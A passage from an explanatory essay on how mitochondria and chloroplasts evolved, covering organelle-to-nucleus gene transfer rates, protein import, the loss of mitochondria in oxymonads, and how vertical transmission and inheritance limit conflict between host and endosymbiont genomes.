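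Timmis's group later repeated the test using the altered plants as either fathers or mothers. With altered fathers, 13 of 146,000 seedlings were resistant, or about one in 11,000, compared with only one of 273,000 with altered mothers. The rate was probably higher with altered fathers because chloroplasts break down as pollen develops, which releases their DNA close to the nucleus.

Also in 2003, Stegemann, Hartmann and colleagues measured the transfer rate in somatic cells, which do not become pollen or eggs. They inserted a similar resistance gene into tobacco chloroplasts by firing DNA-coated gold particles into the leaves, then grew tissue from the altered plants on a medium containing kanamycin. Resistant shoots typically appeared after three to six weeks. The researchers estimated one transfer in about five million cells, a rate roughly 300 times lower than in pollen.

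Peter Thorsness and Thomas Fox had already run a similar test on yeast in 1990. They used a strain that could not make uracil, a building block of RNA, because one of its nuclear genes was faulty. They put a working copy of that gene on a small ring of DNA inside the mitochondria, where it had no effect. A cell could then grow without added uracil only if the ring reached the nucleus, which happened about twice per 100,000 cells in each generation. The ring also carried a mitochondrial gene that yeast needs for respiration, so they could look for movement from the nucleus to the mitochondria. Movement in that direction was at least 100,000 times rarer.

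*Molecular Poltergeists* points out that the yeast test counted DNA arriving in the nucleus, whether or not it joined a chromosome. *Frequent somatic transfer of mitochondrial DNA into the nuclear genome* estimates the rate of joining in human cells, based on 12 cases of mitochondrial DNA fused with nuclear DNA in a sample of 587 cancers. Assuming about 1,000 cell divisions between a fertilised egg and a tumour cell, that is 12 events in 587,000 cell generations, or about two per 100,000. Doubling the assumed number of divisions would halve the rate.

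At the tobacco rate of one in 16,000, a million pollen grains should contain about 62 new insertions (1,000,000 / 16,000 = 62.5). The table gives the same calculation for the other experiments.

| Cells | What the researchers counted | Rate | Expected per million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco pollen, 2003 | Chloroplast gene inherited through the nucleus | 1 in 16,000 | about 62 |
| Tobacco egg cells | The same | 1 in 273,000 (a single case) | about 4 |
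| Tobacco somatic cells | Chloroplast gene active in the nucleus | 1 in 5 million | 0.2 |
| Yeast | Mitochondrial DNA reaching the nucleus | 2 in 100,000 per generation | 20 per generation |
| Human cancers | Mitochondrial DNA joined to nuclear DNA | 2 in 100,000 per generation | 20 per generation |

The tobacco and yeast figures are probably too low, because these tests detect only transfers that carry the whole marker gene. The figures also come from modern organisms, and the rate depends on how well a cell repairs its DNA. Gonzalez-Duran, Kroop and colleagues (2025), in *Suppression of plastid-to-nucleus gene transfer by DNA double-strand break repair*, found that impaired repair raised the transfer rate in tobacco's male reproductive cells by a factor of 5 to 20. They think this is because breaks stay open longer and give stray DNA more places to insert. Nobody knows how well the archaeon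 repaired its DNA, but even at the human rate, a population of a billion cells would gain 20,000 insertions each generation.

Mitochondrial DNA still moves into the nucleus in people. Wei, Schon and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear-embedded mitochondrial DNA sequences in 66,083 human genomes*, found at least one of 1,637 different insertions in more than 99 per cent of the people they studied. Most such insertions are thought to be older than the human species, but one person in eight had an extremely rare one.

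### From stray DNA to working gene

Most inserted DNA does nothing. To replace the organelle's own copy, a transferred gene needs a promoter (a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on) that works in the nucleus. It also needs a signal that marks where its message ends. If the protein has to work in the organelle, the gene must also encode a tag that directs the protein there.

Timmis's group also studied how a transferred gene becomes active. The tobacco plants from their earlier screens often carried a second chloroplast gene in the nucleus. This gene could protect cells against a different antibiotic, but it was silent because it still had a chloroplast promoter. The researchers grew large numbers of cells with that antibiotic and examined the survivors. In most cases a deletion, an inversion or some other rearrangement had brought the gene under the control of a strong nuclear promoter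 nearby.

The researchers had put that promoter there to run the kanamycin gene. The transferred gene never picked up one of the plant's own promoters, so this must happen much less often in nature. In two plant lines, the gene worked without any rearrangement, apparently because it had arrived in so many copies that its chloroplast promoter, which is weakly active in the nucleus, produced enough protein. Chloroplast DNA is also rich in the letters A and T, as are the signals that mark the end of a nuclear gene's message, so it contains some of these signals by chance.

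A transferred gene may not last long enough to become useful. Sheppard and Timmis (2009), in *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, studied nine tobacco lines in which kanamycin resistance did not pass to offspring in the expected proportions, and found that the plants had deleted the new gene. In some lines this happened during ordinary growth, so seeds from different parts of the same plant differed. About half of new insertions in tobacco are this unstable. *Chlamydiae Has Contributed at Least 55 Genes to Plantae* reviews evidence that plants quickly lose or scramble most recent insertions. So although DNA transfer is common, it rarely transfers a working gene. These rare events could still add up over the hundreds of millions of years of the merger.

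### Getting the protein back in

The cell makes proteins from nuclear genes outside the organelle, because the ribosomes that read those genes are in the main body of the cell. Most proteins headed for the inside of the mitochondrion have an address tag at the front, usually 15 to 50 amino acids long. The tag coils into a helix that is positively charged on one side and repels water on the other.

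Receptors on the mitochondrion's outer membrane bind the tag and feed the protein, still an unfolded chain, into a channel called the TOM complex. A second channel, TIM23, takes it through the inner membrane. Respiration keeps the inside of that membrane negatively charged, which pulls the positively charged tag inwards. A motor protein then uses ATP to draw in the rest of the chain. An enzyme cuts off the tag, and other proteins help the chain fold. Chloroplasts have a similar pair of channels, TOC and TIC.

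A bacterial gene could acquire such a tag by chance, because the receptors recognise a general pattern of charge and shape that many different sequences fit. In the 1980s, experiments on yeast showed that a few per cent of random fragments of bacterial DNA could encode a working tag.

The channels and the motor are harder to explain, because transferred genes could not serve the organelle until their proteins had a way in. Evolution adapted some of the parts from existing proteins, such as the motor protein, which descends from one that bacteria use to help other proteins fold. Kay and colleagues found that genes for protein import were among the first to duplicate after the merger, which suggests that import began early. Before it began, the protein from a transferred gene could work only in the host's part of the cell. Many bacterial genes ended up serving the host this way, and the enzymes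 that break down sugar in the main body of human cells are largely of bacterial type.

### Why genes rarely move back

Once the protein can return to the organelle, the cell has two working copies of the gene, one in the nucleus and one in the organelle, and needs only one. If the nuclear copy breaks first, the cell relies on the organelle's copy again, and another copy may reach the nucleus later. If the organelle's copy breaks first, the organelle depends on the nucleus, and the yeast experiment suggests that a replacement almost never moves from the nucleus to the organelle. If the organelle's copy broke first in only one of every hundred such episodes, the chance that the gene would still be in the organelle after 500 episodes would be 0.99^500, or less than one per cent. The gene would almost certainly end up in the nucleus even if the move brought no advantage.

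Genes move mostly from organelles to the nucleus because cells usually have many organelles and one nucleus. Human cells contain from hundreds to tens of thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA, according to *Changes to the mtDNA copy number during yeast culture growth*. If one mitochondrion bursts, the cell will survive, and loose DNA will be left near its chromosomes. If the nucleus burst, the cell would probably die before any nuclear genes could enter a mitochondrion's DNA.

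Doolittle extended this argument to food in *You are what you eat* (1998). A single-celled predator that eats bacteria releases their DNA inside itself at every meal. Occasionally a bacterial gene enters the nucleus and does the same job as one of the predator's own genes, which can then decay. No gene can go the other way, because the prey is dead. Over many generations, bacterial genes would replace many of the predator's own, even if they were no better. If so, the replacements should come from many kinds of bacteria, not just the ancestor of mitochondria. *Chlamydiae Has Contributed at Least 55 Genes to Plantae* cites a survey that found bacterial genes in several microbes that eat bacteria, which fits this prediction. The argument requires a host that could swallow prey, and biologists disagree about whether the archaeon could. A host that repeatedly took in short-lived endosymbionts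 would have gained bacterial genes in much the same way.

Another explanation is that genes were safer in the nucleus. Organelles mostly multiply by copying themselves, without the regular reshuffling of genes that sexual reproduction gives the nucleus. In a small population that reproduces this way, the copies with the fewest harmful mutations will sometimes die out by chance. Without reshuffling, they can't be recreated, so harmful mutations build up. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Natural selection would favour cells in which an important gene had escaped it by moving to the nucleus.

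Mutations in the nucleus can also compensate for damage in the organelle, but *The Red Queen in mitochondria* leaves open whether the nucleus can always keep up. It proposes testing this in yeast with altered versions of the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA, which can raise the mutation rate 10 to 5,000 times.

Muller's ratchet cannot be the whole explanation. Plant mitochondrial genes change unusually slowly, so they are hardly decaying faster than nuclear genes, yet flowering plants have repeatedly moved mitochondrial genes to the nucleus fairly recently. The one-way movement of genes to the nucleus is enough to explain these transfers, whether or not the genes that stay behind face a greater risk of decay.

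### Dependence without benefit

The processes behind the merger can make two organisms depend on each other even when neither gains anything, although accounts of the merger often treat dependence as a trade in which each partner gave up some ability in return for a better service from the other. If the host leaks an amino acid that the bacterium can already make, the bacterium may lose the gene for it. The bacterium can then no longer live alone, though neither it nor the host is better off than before. Human skills that fade because a machine does the work instead would be a similar case.

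Dependence can also grow when one partner masks the effects of the other's mutations. Suppose a host protein happens to stick to a bacterial protein and stabilize it. A mutation that would make the bacterial protein unstable on its own now does no harm, so it can spread by chance. The bacterium then needs the host's protein, although the pair works no better than the bacterial protein once did by itself. Biologists call this constructive neutral evolution. Speijer's account of the mitochondrion's extra protein parts is similar, except that the weakening came before the extra parts were added.

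These changes are hard to reverse. Thousands of different mutations can ruin a gene, but usually only the exact reverse mutation will repair it, and a gene that has been lost entirely cannot be repaired. Selection may also have favored some of the losses, since a bacterium that copies less DNA can divide sooner and uses less of the host's food. Two billion years later, it is hard to tell which losses spread by chance and which spread because they helped. Either way, a partnership can become impossible to leave without having benefited either side.

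### Why some genes stayed

Gene transfer has never removed every gene from the mitochondria of an organism that respires with oxygen. Even the malaria parasite, which has one of the smallest mitochondrial genomes known, keeps three protein-coding genes. All 13 proteins encoded by human mitochondrial genes are parts of the machinery for making ATP, as are seven of the eight major ones in yeast.

One explanation for why mitochondria kept some genes is that the proteins those genes encode are hard to import. Many of these proteins sit inside the inner membrane and are made largely of stretches that repel water. If the cell made them outside the mitochondrion, they might clump together or end up in the wrong membrane. One difficulty with this explanation is that some nuclear genes also encode water-repelling proteins of the inner membrane, including the carrier that exports ATP.

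John Allen, a biochemist, proposed instead that the genes stayed because the organelle has to control them locally. Respiration and photosynthesis pass electrons along a chain of proteins, and if one part is in short supply, electrons can leak out and form reactive molecules that damage cells. A gene in the same compartment can respond to the shortage. If the gene were in the nucleus, the cell would have to send the new part to hundreds of mitochondria, most of which would not need it. Lane and Martin's argument about energy relies on the same idea.

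These two explanations are hard to separate because they mostly predict that the same genes would stay. The proteins at the core of the electron chain are also among the most water-repelling. In 2016, Iain Johnston and Ben Williams compared about 2,000 mitochondrial genomes and found that two features together best accounted for which genes had stayed. One was how strongly the protein repels water, and the other was how rich the gene is in the letters G and C, which bind each other more tightly than A and T. The result supports the import explanation but doesn't rule out local control.

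One of the genes that chloroplasts keep, *rbcL*, encodes the larger part of the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide. This protein dissolves in water, so membranes cannot explain why its gene stayed in the chloroplast. *Transfer of chloroplast rbcL and atpB genes to nucleus enables partial rescue* describes moving this gene and a gene for part of the ATP-making enzyme to the nucleus of *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga. The move is possible, but the algae recovered only some of their ability to grow by photosynthesis, and further mutations may be needed to improve it.

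Animals face an extra barrier to moving genes into the nucleus because their mitochondria use a slightly different genetic code. A three-letter sequence that means "add an amino acid" in a human mitochondrion means "stop" in a nuclear gene, so a human mitochondrial gene that moved today would usually produce a shortened, useless protein. This may explain why animals no longer transfer working genes, but it can't explain why plants, whose mitochondria use the standard code, also keep some mitochondrial genes.

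### Cells that stopped needing respiration

Some eukaryotes moved into places with little or no oxygen, such as animal guts, and no longer needed to respire. Their mitochondria shrank further, and most of these reduced organelles have no DNA. This loss fits the import and local control explanations equally well, because the respiration genes were what had kept DNA in the organelle.

*Evidence for an Independent Hydrogenosome-to-Mitosome Transition in the CL3 Lineage of Fornicates* describes most stages of the process in the Metamonada, the microbes with much-reduced mitochondria. The sexually transmitted parasite *Trichomonas* has hydrogenosomes, which make both ATP and hydrogen. Other species have organelles that no longer make ATP but may still release hydrogen. The gut parasite *Giardia* has mitosomes, tiny remnants that make neither. The loss is not always permanent, as the fish parasite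 *Spironucleus* is thought to have regained ATP production in its organelle by acquiring genes from other organisms.

Mitosomes survive because cells need mitochondria for more than energy. Many enzymes, including some that copy and repair DNA, contain small clusters of iron and sulphur atoms. Mitochondria begin making these clusters through the ISC pathway, which they inherited from their alphaproteobacterial ancestor. *Giardia* still uses its mitosomes for this. Biologists long thought that no eukaryote could live without some form of mitochondrion.

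In *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016) reported an exception, *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the digestive tracts of animals. Electron microscopes had never shown a mitochondrion in its cells, but that was weak evidence because other researchers had often overlooked small mitochondrial remnants. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* reports that the team searched the organism's genome for relatives of the nuclear genes that serve mitochondria in other eukaryotes and found none. The ISC pathway was also missing, replaced by a set of genes called SUF, which does the same job in bacteria.

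The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* probably acquired SUF genes before they lost the mitochondrion. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* reports that *Paratrimastix*, the closest relative in the comparison, has both SUF genes and a remnant of the mitochondrion. The *Monocercomonoides* proteins lack the tag that directs proteins into organelles, and they did not enter the organelles when researchers put them into *Trichomonas* and yeast. They therefore appear to work in the main body of the cell, where they could have made the mitochondrial pathway redundant. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion had lost its own genes in the same way long before, but this time the whole organelle became unnecessary.

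*Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* reports the same complete loss in two more species. All three belong to the oxymonads, a group that diversified about 100 million years ago, so the loss is probably at least that old.

### Whose genes are in the nucleus?

The organelle lost nearly all its genes, but many genes in eukaryotic genomes came from bacteria. In *Bacterial Genes Outnumber Archaeal Genes in Eukaryotic Genomes*, Brueckner and Martin (2020) compared proteins from 150 eukaryotes with those of 5,443 bacteria and 212 archaea. On average, 56 per cent of the eukaryotic genes they could trace to one group or the other were bacterial. The share was 53 per cent in lineages that never had chloroplasts and 61 per cent in photosynthetic ones, which had gained more genes from cyanobacteria.

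The balance can shift when a eukaryote becomes dependent on another cell. In *Encephalitozoon intestinalis*, a parasite that lives inside human cells, only 14 per cent of the genes are bacterial. Most of the missing genes were involved in metabolism, which the parasite can rely on its host cell for.

Other counts give bacteria a much larger majority. *Physiology, phylogeny, early evolution, and GAPDH* puts the ratio at three to one and argues that counting each gene as one vote would favour a "bacterial origin of eukaryotes". *Breaking through a phylogenetic impasse* cites estimates of 30 per cent bacterial and 7 per cent archaeal genes in yeast, and 36 and 4 per cent in humans, with no known relatives in either group for most of the remaining human genes. Part of the difference comes from the databases. Brueckner and Martin had about 26 bacterial genomes for every archaeal one, which made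 chance matches with bacterial genes more likely. They corrected for this by comparing smaller samples, which is one reason to prefer their smaller bacterial majority.

Tobiasson and colleagues challenge even that. They kept only gene families that are widespread among eukaryotes and statistically compared the possible closest relatives of each family. In the 4,290 groups of genes with a clear enough answer, Asgard archaea alone received half of the total support. The study used many Asgard genomes, which matter because a gene of archaeal origin may look bacterial if the databases lack its archaeal relatives. A gene that occurs in only a few eukaryotes counts in Brueckner and Martin's genome averages but not in this study. The two results measure different things, but together they suggest that the oldest shared genes are roughly balanced between archaeal and bacterial origins, while most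 whole genomes contain slightly more genes of bacterial origin.

Few of the bacterial genes clearly came from the ancestor of mitochondria. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* estimates that 4 to 7 per cent of them have specifically alphaproteobacterial relatives. If about half of all the genes are bacterial, that is only 2 to 4 per cent of the total. The true share may be higher, because two billion years of gene exchange among bacteria could have hidden where many of them came from. The others could have come from food, as Doolittle argued, or from earlier partners that left no organelle. A large bacterial share in the nucleus is therefore poor evidence that the ancestor of mitochondria did well.

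Rainey's worry that humans would be the subordinate partner depends on what "subordinate" means. If it means having fewer surviving genes, the archaeon may be the subordinate partner in yeast. But *Breaking through a phylogenetic impasse* reports that yeast's archaeal genes are more often essential, more active and more closely connected to other parts of the cell than its bacterial genes. The archaeal genes tend to handle the copying and reading of DNA, while the bacterial ones mostly handle metabolism. The archaeal genes therefore have more influence over how the cell runs, despite being fewer.

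The oxymonads lost their mitochondria and survived, having first acquired a substitute from other bacteria. No mitochondrion, however, is known to have returned to life outside a cell. A human mitochondrion has 37 genes, too few for it to make its own membranes, copy its own DNA or produce most of the proteins it needs to respire.

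## How the two partners came to reproduce as one

A bacterium that can grow only inside its host's cells may still harm the host. The typhus bacterium, for example, can kill the person it infects and still spread, because body lice carry it to new people. The ancestor of mitochondria could have kept a similar relationship with the archaeon. Biologists use an organism's "interests" as shorthand for whatever would leave it more descendants. The two partners' interests align only to the extent that the endosymbiont's descendants depend on the host's descendants.

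### Sharing offspring

In vertical transmission, a host passes its endosymbionts to its offspring. In horizontal transmission, endosymbionts move between unrelated hosts, or a host picks them up from its surroundings. For a single-celled host, vertical transmission needs no special machinery at first. When an archaeon with bacteria inside it divides, each bacterium ends up in one daughter cell or the other. If this happens at random, the chance that one daughter gets none is 1 in 2 with two bacteria, 1 in 8 with four, and 1 in 512 with ten.

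A simple model shows how vertical transmission affects the harm an endosymbiont does. Suppose a strain gets a share v of its spread through its host's offspring and the remaining 1 − v by infecting other hosts. A mutation then makes the strain take more from its host, which cuts the host's offspring by a fraction c but raises the strain's spread to other hosts by a fraction b. The strain's total spread changes from 1 to v(1 − c) + (1 − v)(1 + b), so the harm increases the strain's spread only if c is less than (1 − v)b/v.

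If the mutation raises spread to other hosts by half (b = 0.5) and the strain gets half its spread through host offspring (v = 0.5), the mutation benefits the strain as long as it reduces the host's offspring by less than half. At v = 0.9, the limit falls to about 5.6 per cent. At v = 1, the strain spreads only through host offspring, so it cannot benefit from a mutation that reduces them, and any mutation that gives the host more offspring benefits the strain in the same proportion. Rainey's proposal for making humans and AI devices reproduce together relies on this effect.

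The model treats v as fixed, but in nature it changes as an infection spreads. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, notes that almost all parasites with vertical transmission also spread horizontally. A parasite that harms its hosts and reaches only their offspring should die out with them, so a strictly vertical endosymbiont usually has to help its host at least as much as it harms it. The review also describes a feedback in parasites that use both routes, in which transmission to offspring becomes more important as infections become more common, because fewer uninfected hosts remain.

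Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014), in *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, tested how the route of transmission affects cucumber mosaic virus in thale cress. They passed three strains through five rounds of infection, either only through seeds, only between unrelated plants, or by alternating the two routes. They then infected plants from the original stock with the resulting viruses. One strain had originally reduced a plant's seed weight by 75 per cent. After five rounds through seeds the reduction was 58 per cent, and after five rounds between unrelated plants it was still 74 per cent. The second strain changed similarly, while the third showed only a small drop that could have been due to chance. The plants had also adapted to the virus, which reduced the harm further but left them less resistant to the original strains.

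*Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* describes an experiment on a virus that lives inside bacteria. Contrary to the simple prediction, frequent chances to infect new bacteria did not make infection more harmful overall. The viruses evolved traits that harmed the ancestral bacteria, but the bacteria evolving alongside them grew better. Only bacteria from the treatment with rare horizontal spread grew significantly faster than their infected ancestors.

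Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild (2023), in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*, modelled hosts that could evolve to clear an infection faster but had fewer offspring as a result. Even when every offspring of an infected host caught the infection, host and pathogen could escalate against each other, and the pathogen could end up more deadly than it would have been without vertical transmission. Milder outcomes were more likely when horizontal spread required too much damage to the host, when clearing the infection greatly reduced the host's number of offspring, or when the host population could grow quickly. The pathogen in this model could always infect unrelated hosts too, so the result does not contradict the worked example at v = 1. It shows that reliable inheritance is not enough to ensure a mild outcome when the pathogen can also spread horizontally.

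### Joining strangers and joining kin

Partners need shared offspring more when they are unrelated. Queller (2000), in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, distinguished fraternal transitions in individuality, which join kin, from egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners. Animal bodies and insect colonies came from fraternal transitions. Queller argues that close kinship allowed some cells or insects to give up reproduction. An animal's skin cells can give it up because the animal's eggs or sperm carry the same genes.

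The eukaryotic cell came from an egalitarian transition, meaning one in which both lineages keep reproducing. The term does not imply that they have equal influence over the cell. If the bacterium had stopped reproducing, the archaeon's offspring would have carried only the few bacterial genes that had moved into the archaeon's DNA. Both partners therefore had to keep reproducing together.

According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, related cells benefit from joining mainly because a larger group can do things a single cell cannot, while unrelated partners benefit mainly from having different abilities.

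*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) uses the same division to explain where conflict arises. The cells of an early embryo are genetically identical, so apart from new mutations, whatever spreads one cell's genes spreads them all. The bacterium and archaeon that merged had different genomes, so spreading one partner's genes did not necessarily spread the other's. Bourke argues that multicellular life could begin without conflict among its cells partly because earlier transitions had already brought the conflict between merged genomes under control.

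Bourke also discusses the biologist Jacobus Boomsma's proposal that a new organism begins when formerly independent units commit irreversibly to the whole. For organelles, this is when the host cell completely encloses them and they reproduce only with it. Bourke finds the criterion valuable but notes that it does not fully explain how the closed arrangement evolves. *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* offers one possible answer. Bacteria of different strains often make toxins against one another, leaving them less energy for growth. A host that passes on just one strain avoids that waste immediately, so selection can favour hosts that control which bacteria their offspring receive.

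### Competition inside the cell

The worked model treats all the endosymbionts in a host as one strain, but a cell may contain hundreds of slightly different mitochondria. A variant that copies itself faster can become more common inside the cell even if it does less for the cell. Strict vertical transmission does not prevent this, because the variants in a cell still compete with each other for places in its offspring.

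Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019), in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, separated the effect of the transmission route from the effect of kinship among the endosymbionts in one host. They measured kinship as R, which is 1 if the endosymbionts are genetically identical and 0 if they are no more alike than random members of the population. They calculated the stable share of its resources that an endosymbiont would devote to helping its host. In the simplest case, where this help improves the host's survival and fertility at the same rate, the share is 100 per cent at R = 1, whatever the route. At R = 0.5, it is 67 per cent with entirely vertical transmission and 50 per cent with entirely horizontal transmission.

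Vertical transmission mattered in their model mainly because it kept R high. If ten unrelated endosymbionts from the general population enter each new host, the stable share falls to 10 per cent. If only one enters, its descendants are identical and the share returns to 100 per cent, even though the endosymbionts never pass from host parent to offspring. This assumes that endosymbionts spreading horizontally still benefit when their host lives longer. Typhus would not fit that assumption well, because lice carry it away from dying hosts.

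Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) are more pessimistic in their preprint *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*. Their model includes the effects of chance and assumes that the partners already cannot live apart. Selection among hosts favours helpful endosymbionts, but chance weakens this selection when there are few hosts. Selection among the endosymbionts within each host favours exploitation, and it becomes more effective as their number grows. With strictly vertical transmission, cooperation prevails only if the host population exceeds Kβ/α, where K is the number of endosymbionts per host, β is the advantage an endosymbiont gains by being slightly less cooperative, and α is the resulting disadvantage to the host.

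For example, if each host contains 1,000 endosymbionts and α and β are equal, cooperation requires more than 1,000 hosts. If β is ten times α, it requires more than 10,000 hosts. Microbial populations are often larger than both figures, so strictly vertical transmission would probably have been enough for the archaeon. Horizontal transmission makes cooperation much harder. If every host receives one endosymbiont from elsewhere in each generation, no host population is large enough unless α is more than twice β.

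Hosts in this model also evolve to take more from their endosymbionts, and the two forms of exploitation can cancel out, leaving the host no better off. Lynch and colleagues conclude that many partnerships that look mutually beneficial may be stalemates. But they assume that whatever helps one partner harms the other, so their model leaves out exchanges like the one Imachi and colleagues propose, in which the bacterium's ordinary use of oxygen also protects the archaeon.

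### How cells limit the competition

Most eukaryotes that reproduce sexually get their mitochondria from one parent, usually the mother. If both parents contributed mitochondria, a harmful variant that copies itself quickly could displace the other parent's healthy mitochondria and spread further with each mating. Inheritance from one parent confines the variant to a single line of descent, where selection can remove it along with the organisms it weakens. *Selfish genetic elements* describes this as a widely held explanation for one-parent inheritance, though some biologists have challenged it.

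The bottleneck in egg cells also limits competition. Only a small part of a mother's mitochondrial DNA gives rise to the copies in each mature egg, though biologists dispute how and when the number narrows. Suppose a fifth of her copies are faulty. If each egg's supply descended from ten random copies, about 11 per cent of eggs would have no faulty copies (0.8^10), while in about 3 per cent at least half would be faulty. If it descended from thousands, about a fifth of the copies in nearly every egg would be faulty. The bottleneck therefore creates large differences between offspring, so selection can remove those with the most faulty copies and keep those with none. It also makes the mitochondria in each offspring more alike, which raises R in Leeks and colleagues' model.

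The nucleus also controls the copying of mitochondrial DNA, because it encodes the enzymes that copy it. A variant can still spread if those enzymes copy it more often. *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* cites harmful variants, with mutations in the region that controls the start of copying, that gradually replaced a donor's mitochondrial DNA as an embryo developed. *Mitochondrial Genome Instability in W303-SK1 Yeast Cytoplasmic Hybrids* reports that when researchers swapped mitochondrial DNA between two laboratory strains of yeast, the cells respired and grew less well, so the nuclear and mitochondrial genomes had adapted to each other even within one species. But in cells with a mixture of mitochondrial DNA, which type took over sometimes depended mainly on the mitochondrial sequences, whichever nucleus the cell had.

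Cells can also destroy faulty mitochondria. Healthy animal mitochondria import a protein called PINK1 and break it down. The import depends on the voltage across the inner membrane, which falls when respiration fails. PINK1 then builds up on the outside, where it helps mark the mitochondrion for digestion. This system can miss faulty DNA because mitochondria fuse and share proteins, so proteins encoded by a healthy genome may allow a faulty one to survive.

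*A battle for transmission* describes competition between mitochondrial genomes in fruit flies. One genome had a defect in a respiration gene that caused trouble only at higher temperatures. It disappeared when it competed with a closely related healthy genome, but rose from about 20 to 90 per cent of the copies within four generations when it competed with a more distantly related working one. Most of the fly lines in which it rose eventually died out at the higher temperature. A few survived because the two genomes had recombined, which gave the flies a working version of the gene.

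Gene transfer to the nucleus probably also helped limit the conflict. Once a bacterial gene had moved, it spread with the host's other nuclear genes, so it no longer benefited from helping one mitochondrion outcompete the rest. A mitochondrion with few genes also has fewer ways to exploit the cell, though the remaining conflicts show that it still has some.

### Conflicts that remain

Selfish mitochondria spread even though they do not benefit the organism, or even harm it. Yeast is a good place to look for them because it inherits mitochondria from both parents and can live without respiration. About 1 per cent of yeast cells lose part or all of their mitochondrial genome and form small colonies called petites. Petites grow slowly when oxygen is available and seem rare in nature. Yet *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?* reports that in some crosses between petite and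 normal cells, all the offspring inherit the petite's defective mitochondria. One reason is that the cell can copy a shortened genome more efficiently. *The Red Queen in mitochondria* describes a laboratory experiment in which petites spread through populations that began with only respiring cells, as long as unrelated cells kept mating.

One-parent inheritance reduces competition among mitochondria in animals but has not eliminated selfish ones. *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection* (Gitschlag, Tate and Patel, 2020) examines a roundworm in which selfish mitochondrial DNA multiplies inside individuals while selection between individuals works against it. *Friend turned foe* describes another roundworm case, in which a large deletion in mitochondrial DNA arose spontaneously in a laboratory population. Worms with the deletion developed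 more slowly and had fewer offspring, but the mitochondrial genome carrying it had an advantage in transmission.

In flowering plants, one-parent inheritance creates a conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes. Most of these plants make both seeds and pollen, but their mitochondria usually pass only through seeds. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant making pollen can therefore spread if the plant uses the saved resources to make more seeds. Nuclear genes pass through both seeds and pollen, on average half through each. A plant without pollen would have to make twice as many seeds to pass on its nuclear genes equally well, whereas any increase in seeds helps its mitochondrial genes spread.

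Biologists call this cytoplasmic male sterility. The mitochondrial genes responsible often combine pieces of ordinary genes with sequences of unknown origin. *How did a duplicated gene copy evolve into a restorer-of-fertility gene* suggests that each case arose independently, because the genes differ so much between species. As plants without pollen become more common, pollen becomes scarce and plants that can make it gain an advantage, so selection favours nuclear "restorer" genes that suppress the mitochondrial ones. *In vivo functional analysis of a nuclear restorer PPR protein* describes this kind of arms race between mitochondrial and nuclear genes throughout much of the history of flowering plants.

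A restorer can become so common that all the plants make pollen again, even though the sterility gene remains in their mitochondria. The sterility gene then has an effect only when someone crosses these plants with plants that lack the restorer, as *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* reports for thale cress. Some pairs of genomes that now seem to cooperate may therefore be in a stalemate. Lynch and colleagues infer something similar from their model.

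A weaker conflict may affect animals. Males rarely pass on mitochondria, so natural selection cannot directly remove a mitochondrial mutation that harms only males. Biologists call the expected build-up of such mutations the "mother's curse". In plants, male sterility spreads because it benefits the mitochondria, but in animals these mutations can build up without any such benefit. *A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility* describes a fruit fly mutation that disrupts sperm development without affecting females or the male's other functions. Some nuclear genomes compensate for the mutation and restore fertility completely.

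The evidence that this happens widely is mixed. *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel* reports the effect across many combinations of fruit fly mitochondria and nuclei. *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging*, a 2024 review, finds support in only a few groups of animals, many of which have also produced contradictory results. Most of these species have sex chromosomes, whose effects are hard to separate from those of mitochondria. *Temperature-Sensitive Reproduction and the Physiological and Evolutionary Potential for Mother's Curse* notes that other researchers have questioned early reports that mitochondrial mutations cause infertility only in men.

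### When hosts become dependent

These partnerships involve conflict, but hosts can also fare badly without their partners. In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (2017), Fisher, Henry and colleagues collected experiments in which researchers had removed beneficial bacteria from their hosts. The experiments covered 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi, molluscs and worms. Some of the bacteria lived inside cells and others elsewhere, such as in the gut. Fisher and colleagues measured dependence by how much the host's survival, size, number of offspring or other sign of fitness fell without the bacteria.

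| Bacteria removed | Average fall in host fitness |
|---|---|
| Passed mainly from parent to offspring | 52% |
| Acquired mainly from elsewhere | 21% |
| Provide nutrition | 43% |
| Provide defence | 28% |
| Provide nutrition and pass from parent to offspring | 61% |
| Provide nutrition and come from elsewhere | 19% |

Nutrition may matter more than defence because a host needs food in every generation but protection only when enemies are present. But defence is harder to test, since the result depends on how many enemies the researchers introduce. Hosts were estimated to depend more on bacteria inside their cells than on those outside, but the difference was not significant. Bacteria inside cells were also no more likely to pass from parent to offspring. Hosts in older partnerships were not more dependent either, in the 54 cases for which Fisher and colleagues could find an age.

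The link between vertical transmission and dependence is less certain than the averages suggest. After Fisher and colleagues accounted for kinship among the bacteria, the estimated gap between the two routes was about 37 percentage points, but its 95 per cent range ran from 68 points in the expected direction to 8 in the other. Because that range included zero, the result failed one of their conditions for significance. The range did exclude zero when they reclassified two kinds of bacteria that can come from both parents. Their sample also leaves out harmful bacteria, and it lacks many highly dependent hosts because researchers often cannot remove the bacteria from them.

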